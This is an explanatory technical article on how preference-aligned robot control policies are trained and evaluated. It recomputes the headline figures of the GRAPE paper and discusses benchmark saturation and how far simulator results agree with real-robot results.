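# Evaluating reported success and safety gains from preference-aligned robot policies

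## What preference-aligned robot policies are and what their papers measure

A preference-aligned robot policy is a robot controller trained on comparisons between better and worse behaviour. The controller usually learns first by imitation. People steer a robot arm through a task tens or hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images. For preference alignment, engineers then run the network on tasks, label some of its attempts as better than others, and adjust it to make the better behaviour more likely. The technique comes from language models, where people compare two answers to the same question. Many robotics groups have adopted it since 2024, and they report robots that succeed more often, cope with unfamiliar tasks, collide less and finish sooner.

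### Robot policies and how they learn

A *policy* is the trained model that turns camera images and an instruction ("put the carrot on the plate") into robot movements. It runs in a loop in which the policy computes a movement from the latest image, the arm carries it out, and the next image records the result. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), stresses that completing a task depends on what happens to the objects, not on producing a plausible-looking sequence of actions. Evaluating a policy therefore requires running it, on a real robot or in a simulator, and counting how often it succeeds, rather than just reading its output.

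A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, represents each movement as values from a small fixed set and predicts them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Other policies start from random noise and turn it into a short sequence of movements. A *diffusion policy* removes the noise step by step. A *flow-matching policy* learns a field of velocities that carries the noise to the finished movement more directly, which takes fewer steps, according to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026). These categories overlap. For example, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, generates its movements by flow matching.

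Most VLAs learn from examples of images, instructions and actions, first from large general datasets and then from a smaller one for the particular task or robot, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) means training a policy to copy demonstrated actions. For a policy like OpenVLA the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

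where $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $q$ the instruction, $a_t$ the movement in the demonstration, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$ the probability that the policy gives to that movement. Training raises this probability. (Diffusion and flow-matching policies minimise a squared error instead.) The trouble is that demonstrations contain almost nothing but successes. A robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path ends up in positions that no demonstrator visited, and the training data hold no example of what to avoid there.

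### The preference loss

Preference data add the failures. A *preference pair* consists of two behaviours from the same or a similar situation, one labelled better than the other. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues devised for language models in 2023, turns such pairs into a training loss. For single robot actions, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, write it as

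$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation (image plus instruction), $a^w$ is the better action and $a^l$ is the worse one. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the new policy to that copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Training compares how much more likely each action has become since training began, and pushes the figure for the better action above the figure for the worse one.

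At the start the two policies are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training makes the better action twice as likely and the worse action half as likely. The loss falls to about 0.22. It would fall to the same value if the better action became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. The loss depends only on the size of one ratio relative to the other, so it can fall while both actions become less likely, a weakness that Wu and colleagues try to fix with an extra term. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the robot has improved.

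Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied the loss to whole attempts and named the result *trajectory-wise preference optimization* (TPO). An attempt $\zeta$ takes the place of the single action, and its log-ratio, written here as $L(\zeta)$, adds up the change in log-probability at each step:

$$L(\zeta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q)\Big]$$

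One label covers every step of an attempt. If the robot reaches for a cup, grips it properly, carries it and then drops it, the loss lowers the probability of the good reach and grip along with the drop. To avoid this, *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides attempts into stages (reach, grasp, transport, place) and compares two attempts at a stage only where the previous stage succeeded. It also writes TPO with an average over steps instead of the sum used by Zhang and colleagues, so that long attempts do not count more than short ones.

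The DPO formula is harder to apply to policies that start from noise, because it needs the probability of an action. OpenVLA supplies that probability directly, but it is impractical to calculate for a diffusion policy. In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) instead add noise to the better and the worse behaviour and compare how accurately the policy predicts that noise in each. Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison using velocities. Groups that all describe their method as DPO may therefore be minimising different quantities, and a result for one does not carry over to the rest.

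### One study from start to finish

In the GRAPE study, Zhang and colleagues start with a base policy, as is usual. For one of their two simulators, they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 100 recorded attempts. The base policy later serves as the reference in the loss and as the main *baseline*, a policy they compare the new one against. The reported gain depends a good deal on the base policy's quality, because a policy trained briefly or on few demonstrations leaves many easy mistakes to remove.

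Researchers then run the base policy and record the results. Each attempt at a task, simulated or real, is a *trial* (many authors write "rollout"). Zhang and colleagues ran five trials per task. Researchers choose the tasks and starting positions, and if they reuse them in the final test, the new policy has already trained on data from them. The new policy has also trained on more data than the baseline, so simply comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the preference loss from the effect of the extra data.

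Labelling leaves the most room for choice. Zhang and colleagues scored every trial by combining whether it succeeded, a set of cost functions written by a language model, and the probability that the policy gave to the trial. They then paired the best and worst trials for each task. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) compares the camera images from a trial with those from a few expert demonstrations to calculate how far the robot has got through the demonstrated sequence in the right order. It scores a short segment of a trial by subtracting the progress just before the segment began from the progress at its end. It prefers the segment with the higher score and discards near-ties. Since a task may have several good solutions, it scores each segment against several demonstrations and keeps the best match.

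When the labelling rule checks for the same event as the final test, such as the carrot lying on the plate, training directly optimizes the headline metric. This is legitimate, but the headline metric will probably improve more than anything the rule leaves out.

Training also requires choosing $\beta$, the learning rate, and the number of rounds, since many groups repeat the cycle with new trials from the improved policy. If researchers try several settings and report the one with the best test score, the gain is partly luck. The gain also depends on the *training seed*, which determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed produce different policies, and measuring how much they differ requires repeating the training, not just the tests of one finished policy.

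Researchers then run the old and new policies and compare their *success rates*, the share of trials in which the robot reached the task's stated goal. The sample report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluation, shows how many choices this comparison involves. Two policies each had 20 trials at picking up an energy bar and placing it on a wooden tray, two from each of ten starting arrangements. The evaluators matched these arrangements by overlaying camera images and did not know which policy was running. A trial succeeded if the bar ended up on the tray and the tray on the table, even if the robot knocked into other objects. A stricter rule could have lowered the two success rates by different amounts.

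An increase in success rate can be reported in percentage points or as a relative gain. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 *percentage points* and a *relative gain* of 25%. The relative figure looks more impressive when the baseline is weak, since a rise from 5% to 10% is 5 points but a relative gain of 100%. Near the ceiling, the relative figure understates the change. A rise from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of less than 6%, even though the failure rate halves.

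### Four kinds of claim

The basic claim is that preference-aligned policies succeed more often on *in-domain tasks*, meaning tasks that the training data cover. This claim depends on the success rate and on everything just described.

Many authors also claim transfer to *unseen tasks*, which they say differ from the training data in object, wording, scene or action. The differences vary in size. Zhang and colleagues test new objects, such as drink cans, and reworded instructions. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, move a peg, change the background or alter an object's texture. The measure is again a success rate, so the strength of the claim depends on how new the task was.

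Claims about safety mostly concern collisions. A *collision rate* is the share of trials with at least one contact that meets the paper's definition of a collision. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of their policy for safety by tightening the collision threshold in their cost functions. A robot can also deliver the object but hit something on the way, and an ordinary success rate counts that trial as a success. The *success-but-unsafe rate* is the share of all trials that reached the goal but broke a safety rule.

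The last measure is speed, in seconds or control steps. In *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a real arm's average time to pick up a cube and put it on a plate fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after five rounds of 30 labelled trials. Its success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, pushing behaviour harder towards the preferred extreme lowered the success rate. *PrefPI* reports a decrease of 20% to 30%, but it is unclear whether this means percentage points. An average time also depends on which trials it includes. Failed trials often run until the time limit, so if the average includes them, a policy that merely fails less often will look faster. If the average covers only successes, the two policies being compared may be timed on different sets of starting positions.

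### Whose preferences

Most of these studies obtain preference labels without asking anyone which behaviour they like better. *GRAPE* derives its labels from success checks and cost functions, and Luu and colleagues designed their method to avoid using human judges, whom they consider too expensive. In other studies, the labels come from an operator who steps in when the robot goes wrong. Xia and colleagues mark the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable, while Wu and colleagues rewind the robot and pair its mistake with the operator's correction. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) automatically treats the human's action as better than the one the policy would have produced in the same situation. A takeover does express a human judgement, but only that the current attempt is about to fail.

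Rho and colleagues come closer, since in their method a user picks the preferred trials from each batch. But the preferences they test are for a shorter completion time, a higher detour, or a longer throw, all of which could be ranked with a stopwatch or a ruler.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that separates doing a task from doing it the way a person wants. It contains 312 simulated household tasks built around 37 preferences, such as keeping the arm away from a certain object, picking up a mug by its handle, and choosing a coaster for someone who likes to protect the table. Each trial receives a satisfaction mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task scores zero. *LIBERO-PeRM* first tests policies without any preference-specific training. On preferences about motion, π0.5 completed 97.5% of its trials and scored 24.4% for satisfaction; on preferences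 about skills, such as the mug handle, it scored 100% and 25%. Both satisfaction scores are a quarter of the matching success rate, which is what would result if every successful trial earned the ¼ mark, so they do not imply that one trial in four honoured the request. After supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that respected the preferences, satisfaction on the motion tasks rose to 85.4%, while success was 90%.

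So a policy can have an almost perfect success rate and still almost entirely ignore how the user wanted the task done. The benchmark covers only predefined preferences that can be expressed in language and measured automatically, and all its trials take place in simulation. Li and colleagues surveyed 15 people, who rated the preferences as plausible (8.35 out of 10) and the demonstrations as humanlike (9.11). They did not ask whether people preferred a policy before or after training.

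## How one influential paper calculated its headline percentages

Later papers still refer to GRAPE, the method that introduced trajectory-wise preference optimization. *VLA-RL* (2025), which trains a policy by trial and error in simulation, uses GRAPE as its DPO baseline, and *LaST-R1* (2026) cites it. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in November 2024, revised it in February 2025 and presented it at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The revised abstract reports that success rates rose 51.79% on in-domain tasks and 58.20% on unseen tasks, collision rates fell 37.44%, and attempts took 11.15% fewer steps. The first version gave 60.36% for unseen tasks and 44.31% for collisions. All four figures in the revised abstract are averages of relative changes, so 51.79% is neither a success rate nor a rise of 52 percentage points. The underlying rates appear only in the paper's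 charts and tables.

### The training data and the trials

For the real robot, a Franka arm with a Robotiq gripper, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenVLA on 320 demonstrations: 220 of picking up and placing an object, 50 of pressing a button and 50 of knocking something over. This base policy, OpenVLA-SFT, then attempted 15 tasks five times each. Zhang and colleagues kept 30 of these 75 attempts for preference training, the best and the worst for each task, so the real-robot policy probably learned from only 15 preference pairs.

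Preference training in Simpler-Env, a simulator designed to resemble real-robot tests, used 80 attempts. At five per task, that implies 16 tasks, but the paper classes only four as in-domain, so some tasks it calls "unseen" may have been used in preference training. The amount of data for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, is unclear. Five attempts at each of its 40 sub-tasks would make 200, but the paper reports a total of 20.

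The score that ranks the attempts weights its three parts as follows:

$$R = 0.01\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.01\,R_{\text{ext}} + 2\,I_{\text{success}}$$

Here $R_{\text{self}}$ is the policy's log-probability for the attempt, $R_{\text{ext}}$ comes from the cost functions, and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. $R_{\text{ext}}$ is a product of terms $e^{-C}$, one for each stage of the task. The costs $C$ in the paper's examples are never negative, so $R_{\text{ext}}$ cannot exceed 1 and, in the formula as printed, adds at most 0.01 to the score. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that the weights make the three terms contribute about equally. Success and the policy's log-probability must decide nearly every comparison. Yet when they removed $R_{\text{ext}}$ and trained again, average success in Simpler-Env was 36.8% instead of 43.1%. The code may scale the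 term differently from the paper, or much of that difference may be chance variation between training runs.

The final real-robot test had 30 tasks. Four were in-domain. The other 26 changed the visual surroundings, object, action or wording, or required the robot to follow directions such as "left" and "right", which the paper calls *language grounding*. Each policy had ten trials per task, with the objects in the same starting positions. Besides OpenVLA-SFT, the comparison included a version of OpenVLA trained with ordinary step-by-step DPO, and Octo, another open robot policy.

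The paper's success rates correspond to whole numbers of successful trials. OpenVLA-SFT succeeded in 97 of 300 trials, the DPO version in 118 and GRAPE in 151, which match the reported overall rates of 32.3%, 39.3% and 50.3%. In Simpler-Env, every task's success rate is an even percentage, which suggests 50 trials per task, or 950 per policy across 19 tasks.

### Rebuilding the four figures

Zhang and colleagues give no formula for the figures in their abstract, so the calculations here work backwards from their printed rates. In-domain success rose from 45% to 67.5% on the real robot and from 28% to 43% in Simpler-Env. The mean of the two relative gains is

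$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{67.5-45}{45}+\frac{43-28}{28}\right)=\frac{50.00\%+53.57\%}{2}=51.79\%$$

which matches the abstract to the last digit. The two decimals suggest more precision than the data hold. Another table in the same paper has the simulated rates as 27.5% and 42.5%, before rounding, and with those the formula gives 52.27%.

The figures for collisions and steps are calculated the same way. The collision rate fell by 44.05% on the real robot (from 53.33% to 29.84%) and by 30.83% in simulation (from 66.5% to 46%), for a mean of 37.44%. The average number of steps fell by 11.61% and 10.68%, for a mean of 11.15%. The collision reduction comes from a policy trained for safety and the step reduction from one trained for efficiency, so no single policy achieved all the gains in the abstract. The efficiency policy collided slightly more often on the real robot than the baseline did,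 and the safety policy took slightly more steps.

The 58.20% for unseen tasks is harder to calculate because it combines eight categories. The numbers of trials in the table follow from the task counts above.

| Unseen category | Trials per policy | OpenVLA-SFT | GRAPE | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: visual surroundings | 80 | 35.0% | 55.0% | 20.0 | 57% |
| Real: objects | 40 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 27.5 | 110% |
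| Real: actions | 70 | 24.3% | 35.7% | 11.4 | 47% |
| Real: wording | 40 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 | 11% |
| Real: language grounding | 30 | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 133% |
| Simulated: objects | 150 | 32.7% | 40.7% | 8.0 | 24% |
| Simulated: size and shape | 400 | 29.5% | 41.8% | 12.3 | 42% |
| Simulated: wording | 200 | 28.0% | 47.0% | 19.0 | 68% |

The mean relative gain is 71.73% over the five real categories and 44.67% over the three simulated ones, and the mean of those two means is 58.20%. A simple average over all eight categories would be 61.59%. Zhang and colleagues very likely used the two-step average, because it matches their headline figure exactly, but this is an inference.

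Language grounding raises this figure more than any other category. It has three tasks and 30 trials, about 3% of the unseen trials that each policy ran, but accounts for 23% of the abstract's 58.20%. Without it, the headline would be 50.48%. The baseline succeeded 6 times and GRAPE 14 times, and five of the eight extra successes came from a single task, pushing the button on the right. If the baseline had succeeded once more, a change of one trial in roughly a thousand, the relative gain in this category would have been 100% and the headline about 54.9%, more than three points lower.

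### Why averaging ratios favours weak baselines

Averaging relative gains across tasks can produce a larger headline percentage for the method that adds fewer successes. Suppose two methods start from the same policy, which succeeds in 10% of trials on a hard task and 60% on an easy one. Method A raises the success rate on the hard task to 20%, Method B raises the rate on the easy task to 90%, and neither changes the rate on the other task. With 100 trials on each task, A adds 10 successes and B adds 30. But A's relative gains are 100% and 0%, which average to a headline of 50%, while B's are 0% and 50%, which average to 25%.

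The cause is the division by the baseline rate before averaging:

$$\text{mean relative gain}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_i^{\text{new}}-p_i^{\text{old}}}{p_i^{\text{old}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of categories and $p_i$ is the success rate in category $i$. In GRAPE's real-robot tests, a percentage point gained in language grounding (baseline 20%) counts 2.25 times as much as one gained on reworded instructions (baseline 45%). The formula gives no finite result when the baseline is zero. This happens when GRAPE is compared with Octo, which failed all 70 of its real-robot trials in those two categories.

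Averaging by category does have something going for it. It keeps the 400 simulated trials on size and shape from drowning out the 30 on language grounding, which test a different ability. But percentage points can be averaged by category too, and for the unseen tasks that gives about 18 points on the real robot and 13 in simulation. Counting every trial equally gives almost the same answer, as the rows for unseen tasks show in this restatement of the whole abstract:

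| Claim in the abstract | Setting | OpenVLA-SFT | Aligned policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain success, up 51.79% | Real | 45.0% | 67.5% | +22.5 points |
| | Simulation | 27.5% | 42.5% | +15.0 points |
| Unseen success, up 58.20% | Real | 30.4% | 47.7% | +17.3 points |
| | Simulation | 29.7% | 42.9% | +13.2 points |
| Collision rate, down 37.44% | Real | 53.3% | 29.8% | −23.5 points |
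| | Simulation | 66.5% | 46.0% | −20.5 points |
| Steps per attempt, down 11.15% | Real | 142.3 | 125.8 | −16.5 steps |
| | Simulation | 72.7 | 64.9 | −7.8 steps |

These gains are still sizeable, and the averaging did not inflate them much. Over all 300 real trials, successes rose from 97 to 151, a relative gain of 56%, which is close to both headline figures. This calculation does not show whether 300 trials are enough to rule out chance. The abstract omits the absolute success rates. After alignment, the robot still failed about half of its real trials and more than half of its simulated ones.

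### The gain missing from the abstract

GRAPE improved least on LIBERO, where average success rose from 74.7% to 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues report this 5.5-point increase in their text as a relative gain of 7.36%. They describe all of LIBERO's tasks as in-domain but exclude them from the 51.79% average gain for in-domain tasks. Including LIBERO as a third setting would lower that average to (50.00% + 53.57% + 7.36%) / 3, or 37.0%.

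Part of the contrast comes from the relative scale, because the LIBERO baseline was already high. The 5.5-point gain is still useful, because it removes about a fifth of the failures. It is also unclear how strong the baseline was. For LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues used policies released by the OpenVLA team rather than doing their own supervised fine-tuning. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and the survey *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (2025) both list OpenVLA at 76.5% on the same four groups of tasks. Against that figure, GRAPE's 80.2% is a gain of 3.7 points, and the step-by-step DPO policy in the GRAPE comparison, at 76.2%, shows no gain.

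*VLA-RL* reports that its own policy scores 4.5 points above supervised fine-tuning and 1.8 above GRAPE, so GRAPE's lead over supervised fine-tuning is even narrower there, at 2.7 points. GRAPE's gain on this benchmark is therefore 5.5, 3.7 or 2.7 points, depending on the source. All of these scores are now far below the best results, such as 97.4% for *PLaW-VLA* and 99.7% for *dVLA-RL* (2026).

Another figure in the GRAPE paper appears to be an arithmetic error. Zhang and colleagues write that GRAPE beats the DPO version by an average of 33.14% across the two simulators. The relative gains are 27.89% in Simpler-Env (33.7% to 43.1%) and 5.25% on LIBERO (76.2% to 80.2%), which average 16.57%. The reported figure equals their sum, so someone probably forgot to divide by two.

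### What an abstract should report

Zhang and colleagues use the percent sign for both percentage-point differences and relative gains. In the real-robot results, they describe the increase from the DPO version's 50% to GRAPE's 67.5% as a "17.5% improvement", which is a difference in percentage points. The relative gain would be 35%. Their 46.10% improvement over OpenVLA-SFT in Simpler-Env is a relative gain, as are the figures in the abstract. The 17.5% therefore can't be compared directly with the abstract's 51.79%.

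Reporting both success rates avoids this problem. For the real robot, it would be enough to state that success over 30 tasks rose from 97 to 151 of 300 trials, or from 32% to 50%, compared with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Readers could then calculate the relative gain, the percentage-point gain and the remaining failures, and run a significance test. Simulated results should be reported separately, because a figure that blends real and simulated gains describes neither setting. Authors who also want to give a relative gain should calculate it once from the pooled trials. They should also report the number of training runs.

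The abstract of Liu (2026), which tested DPO on two types of VLA, comes closer to this. One DPO-trained version of OpenVLA improves on supervised fine-tuning by a mean of 10.4 percentage points across LIBERO's four task groups, in 600 trials with three training seeds. That is nearly twice GRAPE's 5.5-point gain on the same benchmark, though it looks far smaller than 51.79%.

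## What success in a simulated benchmark shows

Zhang and colleagues tested GRAPE in three settings, two of which were simulators. A simulator is a program that calculates how the arm and the objects move and draws the images that the policy receives. Researchers can use it to run thousands of trials without resetting a table by hand. The resulting success rate measures how the policy behaves in that program, often on tasks it has already practised there.

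### How the benchmarks work

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated household tasks for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. Most papers on VLAs instead fine-tune a policy on demonstrations from four suites of ten tasks and then test it on the same tasks. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the robot must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location. The Object suite changes the item to be moved, the Goal suite keeps the objects and layout but changes what to do with them, and the Long suite has longer tasks.

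A text file defines each task. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the bowl starts somewhere in a 5 cm square on the table, always facing the same way. The task counts as a success, and the simulation ends, as soon as the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. Neither condition concerns collisions, so some researchers now score the same runs for safety. Liu and colleagues supplied 50 human demonstrations per task and ran 20 test trials per task.

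A policy fine-tuned on LIBERO has therefore seen each test task done 50 times, in the same scene, with the objects within a few centimetres of where they will be in the test. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, argue that this overlap makes the test trivial and hides how well a policy generalises. (Variants such as LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus alter the scenes for this reason.)

RoboMimic is an older benchmark with the same overlap. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues recorded 200 or 300 human demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks. The easiest is lifting a cube, and the hardest is assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it. Each trial starts with the objects in new random positions and counts as either a success or a failure. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) still uses three of the tasks: lifting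 the cube, moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. An imitation policy in the 2021 study already scored 100% on the first two.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its highest success rate, which inflates the result. Each test had 50 trials, and a policy trained on images was tested 30 times. If its true success rate were 80% throughout, the best of 30 independent tests would average about 91% by luck. This does little harm when every method gets the same number of tests. But if researchers test a released baseline once and report the best of many versions of their own policy, luck alone could produce a gain of ten points.

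Simpler-Env is a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) reproduced test setups for two robots, Google's mobile robot and a small arm called WidowX. They replayed recorded movements in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed the real path. They also put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects.

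The simulator determines success from the state of the objects, for example whether the gripper has picked up a drink can. Starting positions follow a grid. The can task has 25 positions and three orientations, for 75 real trials. Li and colleagues ran each of these in simulation with four slightly different arm colours, for 300 simulated trials. Each WidowX task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, has 24 real trials.

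Unlike the policies in the original validation, GRAPE's policy could have adapted to the simulator's images and physics, because its preference data came from Simpler-Env.

### Saturation

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 released policies on LIBERO's four suites, with 200 episodes (trials) per suite. Fifteen policies averaged above 90% success, and the ten best were between 96.4% and 97.9%. At this level a better training method can add only a point or two, and 800 episodes per policy are too few to measure so small a gain.

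The number of episodes needed to tell 97% from 98% follows from a standard formula. It assumes independent episodes, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.0291+0.0196)}{0.01^2}\approx 3{,}800$$

A study needs about 3,800 episodes per policy, or 96 on each of the 40 tasks, to reliably detect a true one-point gain in success rate. With 800 episodes per policy, it would detect that gain only about a quarter of the time, and with 2,000, about half the time. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 50% one takes only about 385 episodes per policy.

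Fan and colleagues used DPO to make π0.5 safer on the Spatial suite, where the base policy had already succeeded in 99.5% of 200 test episodes. It failed only once, so no method could have raised its success rate by more than half a point. The best of three training runs scored 100%, but the three averaged 98.7%. Reporting only the best run would have suggested an improvement, although success fell slightly on average.

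Older gains such as GRAPE's still have value despite saturation. But it is unclear whether the same training would help a policy that starts at 97%, because stronger policies may no longer make the mistakes it removed.

### Agreement between simulator and robot

To find out whether simulated results carry over, researchers run the same policies in both places and compare the success rates. Li and colleagues used two measures. One is the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. The other, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), concerns only the order of the policies, and weights each mistake by how much it matters on the real robot:

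$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate among the pairs that the simulator ordered wrongly. It then averages these values over the $N$ policies, which gives zero if the simulator ordered every pair correctly.

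Across three tasks on the Google robot, the simulated and real success rates of six policies had an average correlation of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. Simulation predicted real success far better than the error in copying recorded demonstrations, which had a correlation of 0.308. Simulation also showed that Octo was very sensitive to the colour of the arm, which nobody had tested on the robot. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29.3% to zero, while that of a less sensitive policy, RT-1-X, fell from 76% to 52%.

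The individual results for picking up the can are less reassuring. Three of the policies come from different stages of a single training run of RT-1, an early Google robot policy.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator | Simulator minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | −21.0 points |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | −12.0 points |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | +0.4 points |
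| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | −19.3 points |
| Octo | 29.3% | 17.0% | −12.3 points |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | −10.6 points |

The correlation for this task is 0.976 and the MMRV is 0.031, both excellent, but the simulator ranks the three best policies in reverse order. Over those three alone, the correlation is −0.93. Three policies are far too few for that number to mean much, but the reversal shows that the high overall correlation comes mostly from the gap between good and bad policies. MMRV stays low because the real differences among the top three are small. Their largest ranking errors are 6.7, 6.7 and 5.4 points, and the other three policies contribute zero, so the average over all six is 3.1 points.

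A study of preference alignment compares a policy with its own fine-tuned copy, and the closest match in the table is the pair of later RT-1 stages. The fully trained version was 14.7 points ahead in simulation but 6.7 points behind on the real robot. With 75 real trials each, that deficit could easily be chance, and a 95% interval for the real difference runs from 17 points behind to 3 points ahead. But the simulated lead lies well outside that interval, so chance in the real trials is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

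A simulated gain mixes the real gain with any change in the simulator's error. If $S$ is a simulated success rate, $R$ the real one and $b=S-R$ the error, then

$$S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{old}}=(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})+(b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}})$$

If the simulator misestimates both policies' success rates by the same amount, the errors cancel and the simulated gain is correct. But the errors can differ even between closely related policies. They were +0.4 and −21.0 points for the two RT-1 stages, which come from the same training run. The errors may also differ between a policy and its fine-tuned copy, although the two share most of what they have learned. Li and colleagues list the less trained RT-1 stage among the policies whose success rates changed most between robot and simulator, and note that some policies are more sensitive to visual differences than others. Preference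 training inside a simulator could change that sensitivity, since it rewards behavior that works with the simulator's images. Part of the gain would then be adaptation to the simulator and would disappear on a robot.

Yang and colleagues later tested four policies trained only on real data, comparing each policy's success rate on their 120 simulated tasks with its rating in RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark. The policies ranked in the same order on both, and the Pearson correlation was 0.68. The orders would match by chance one time in 24, so this is moderately good evidence that the simulator can rank *different* policies. But the simulated success rates ranged from 3.4% to 28.0%, and none of the policies was a preference-aligned copy of another.

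A useful experiment would test a policy before and after preference alignment, on matching tasks in simulation and on a real robot, and compare the two gains. The GRAPE paper provides part of this evidence, since success rose both on the real robot and in Simpler-Env. But Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each setting, and the tasks differed between settings, so the two gains don't validate the simulator.

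### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

Researchers who can afford only a few real trials can use them to measure the simulator's error instead of assuming that it is small. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turn this idea into a confidence interval for the real success rate that remains valid even if the simulator is badly wrong. The procedure has five steps:

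1. Decide which objects and starting positions the result should apply to, and draw a large random sample of setups from them.
2. Build a simulated version of every setup and run the policy on all of them.
3. Choose a small random subset, and run the policy on the real robot there too.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's error.
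5. Add that average to the mean simulated score, and calculate an interval that allows for chance in both parts.

With $n$ paired setups, $N$ simulated only, real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

Suppose a policy averages 60% over 760 simulated setups. On the 60 setups that also had real trials, it averages 62% in simulation and 50% on the robot. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the overall 60% gives an estimate of 48% on the robot. The interval for this estimate assumes only that scores lie between fixed limits, and it holds for any number of trials.

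Whether this saves real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts *individual* outcomes. Extra simulations can nearly eliminate the uncertainty in the second term, but the first is still estimated from only $n$ real trials. The combined estimate is more precise than the real trials alone only if the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real scores $Y_i$. When real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5, because the variance of the difference is then $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the real scores.

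Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They first evaluated a diffusion policy trained only to pick up a tomato on picking up the other objects. With 60 real trials and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated setups narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points and reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a fine-tuned π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they restricted π0 to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

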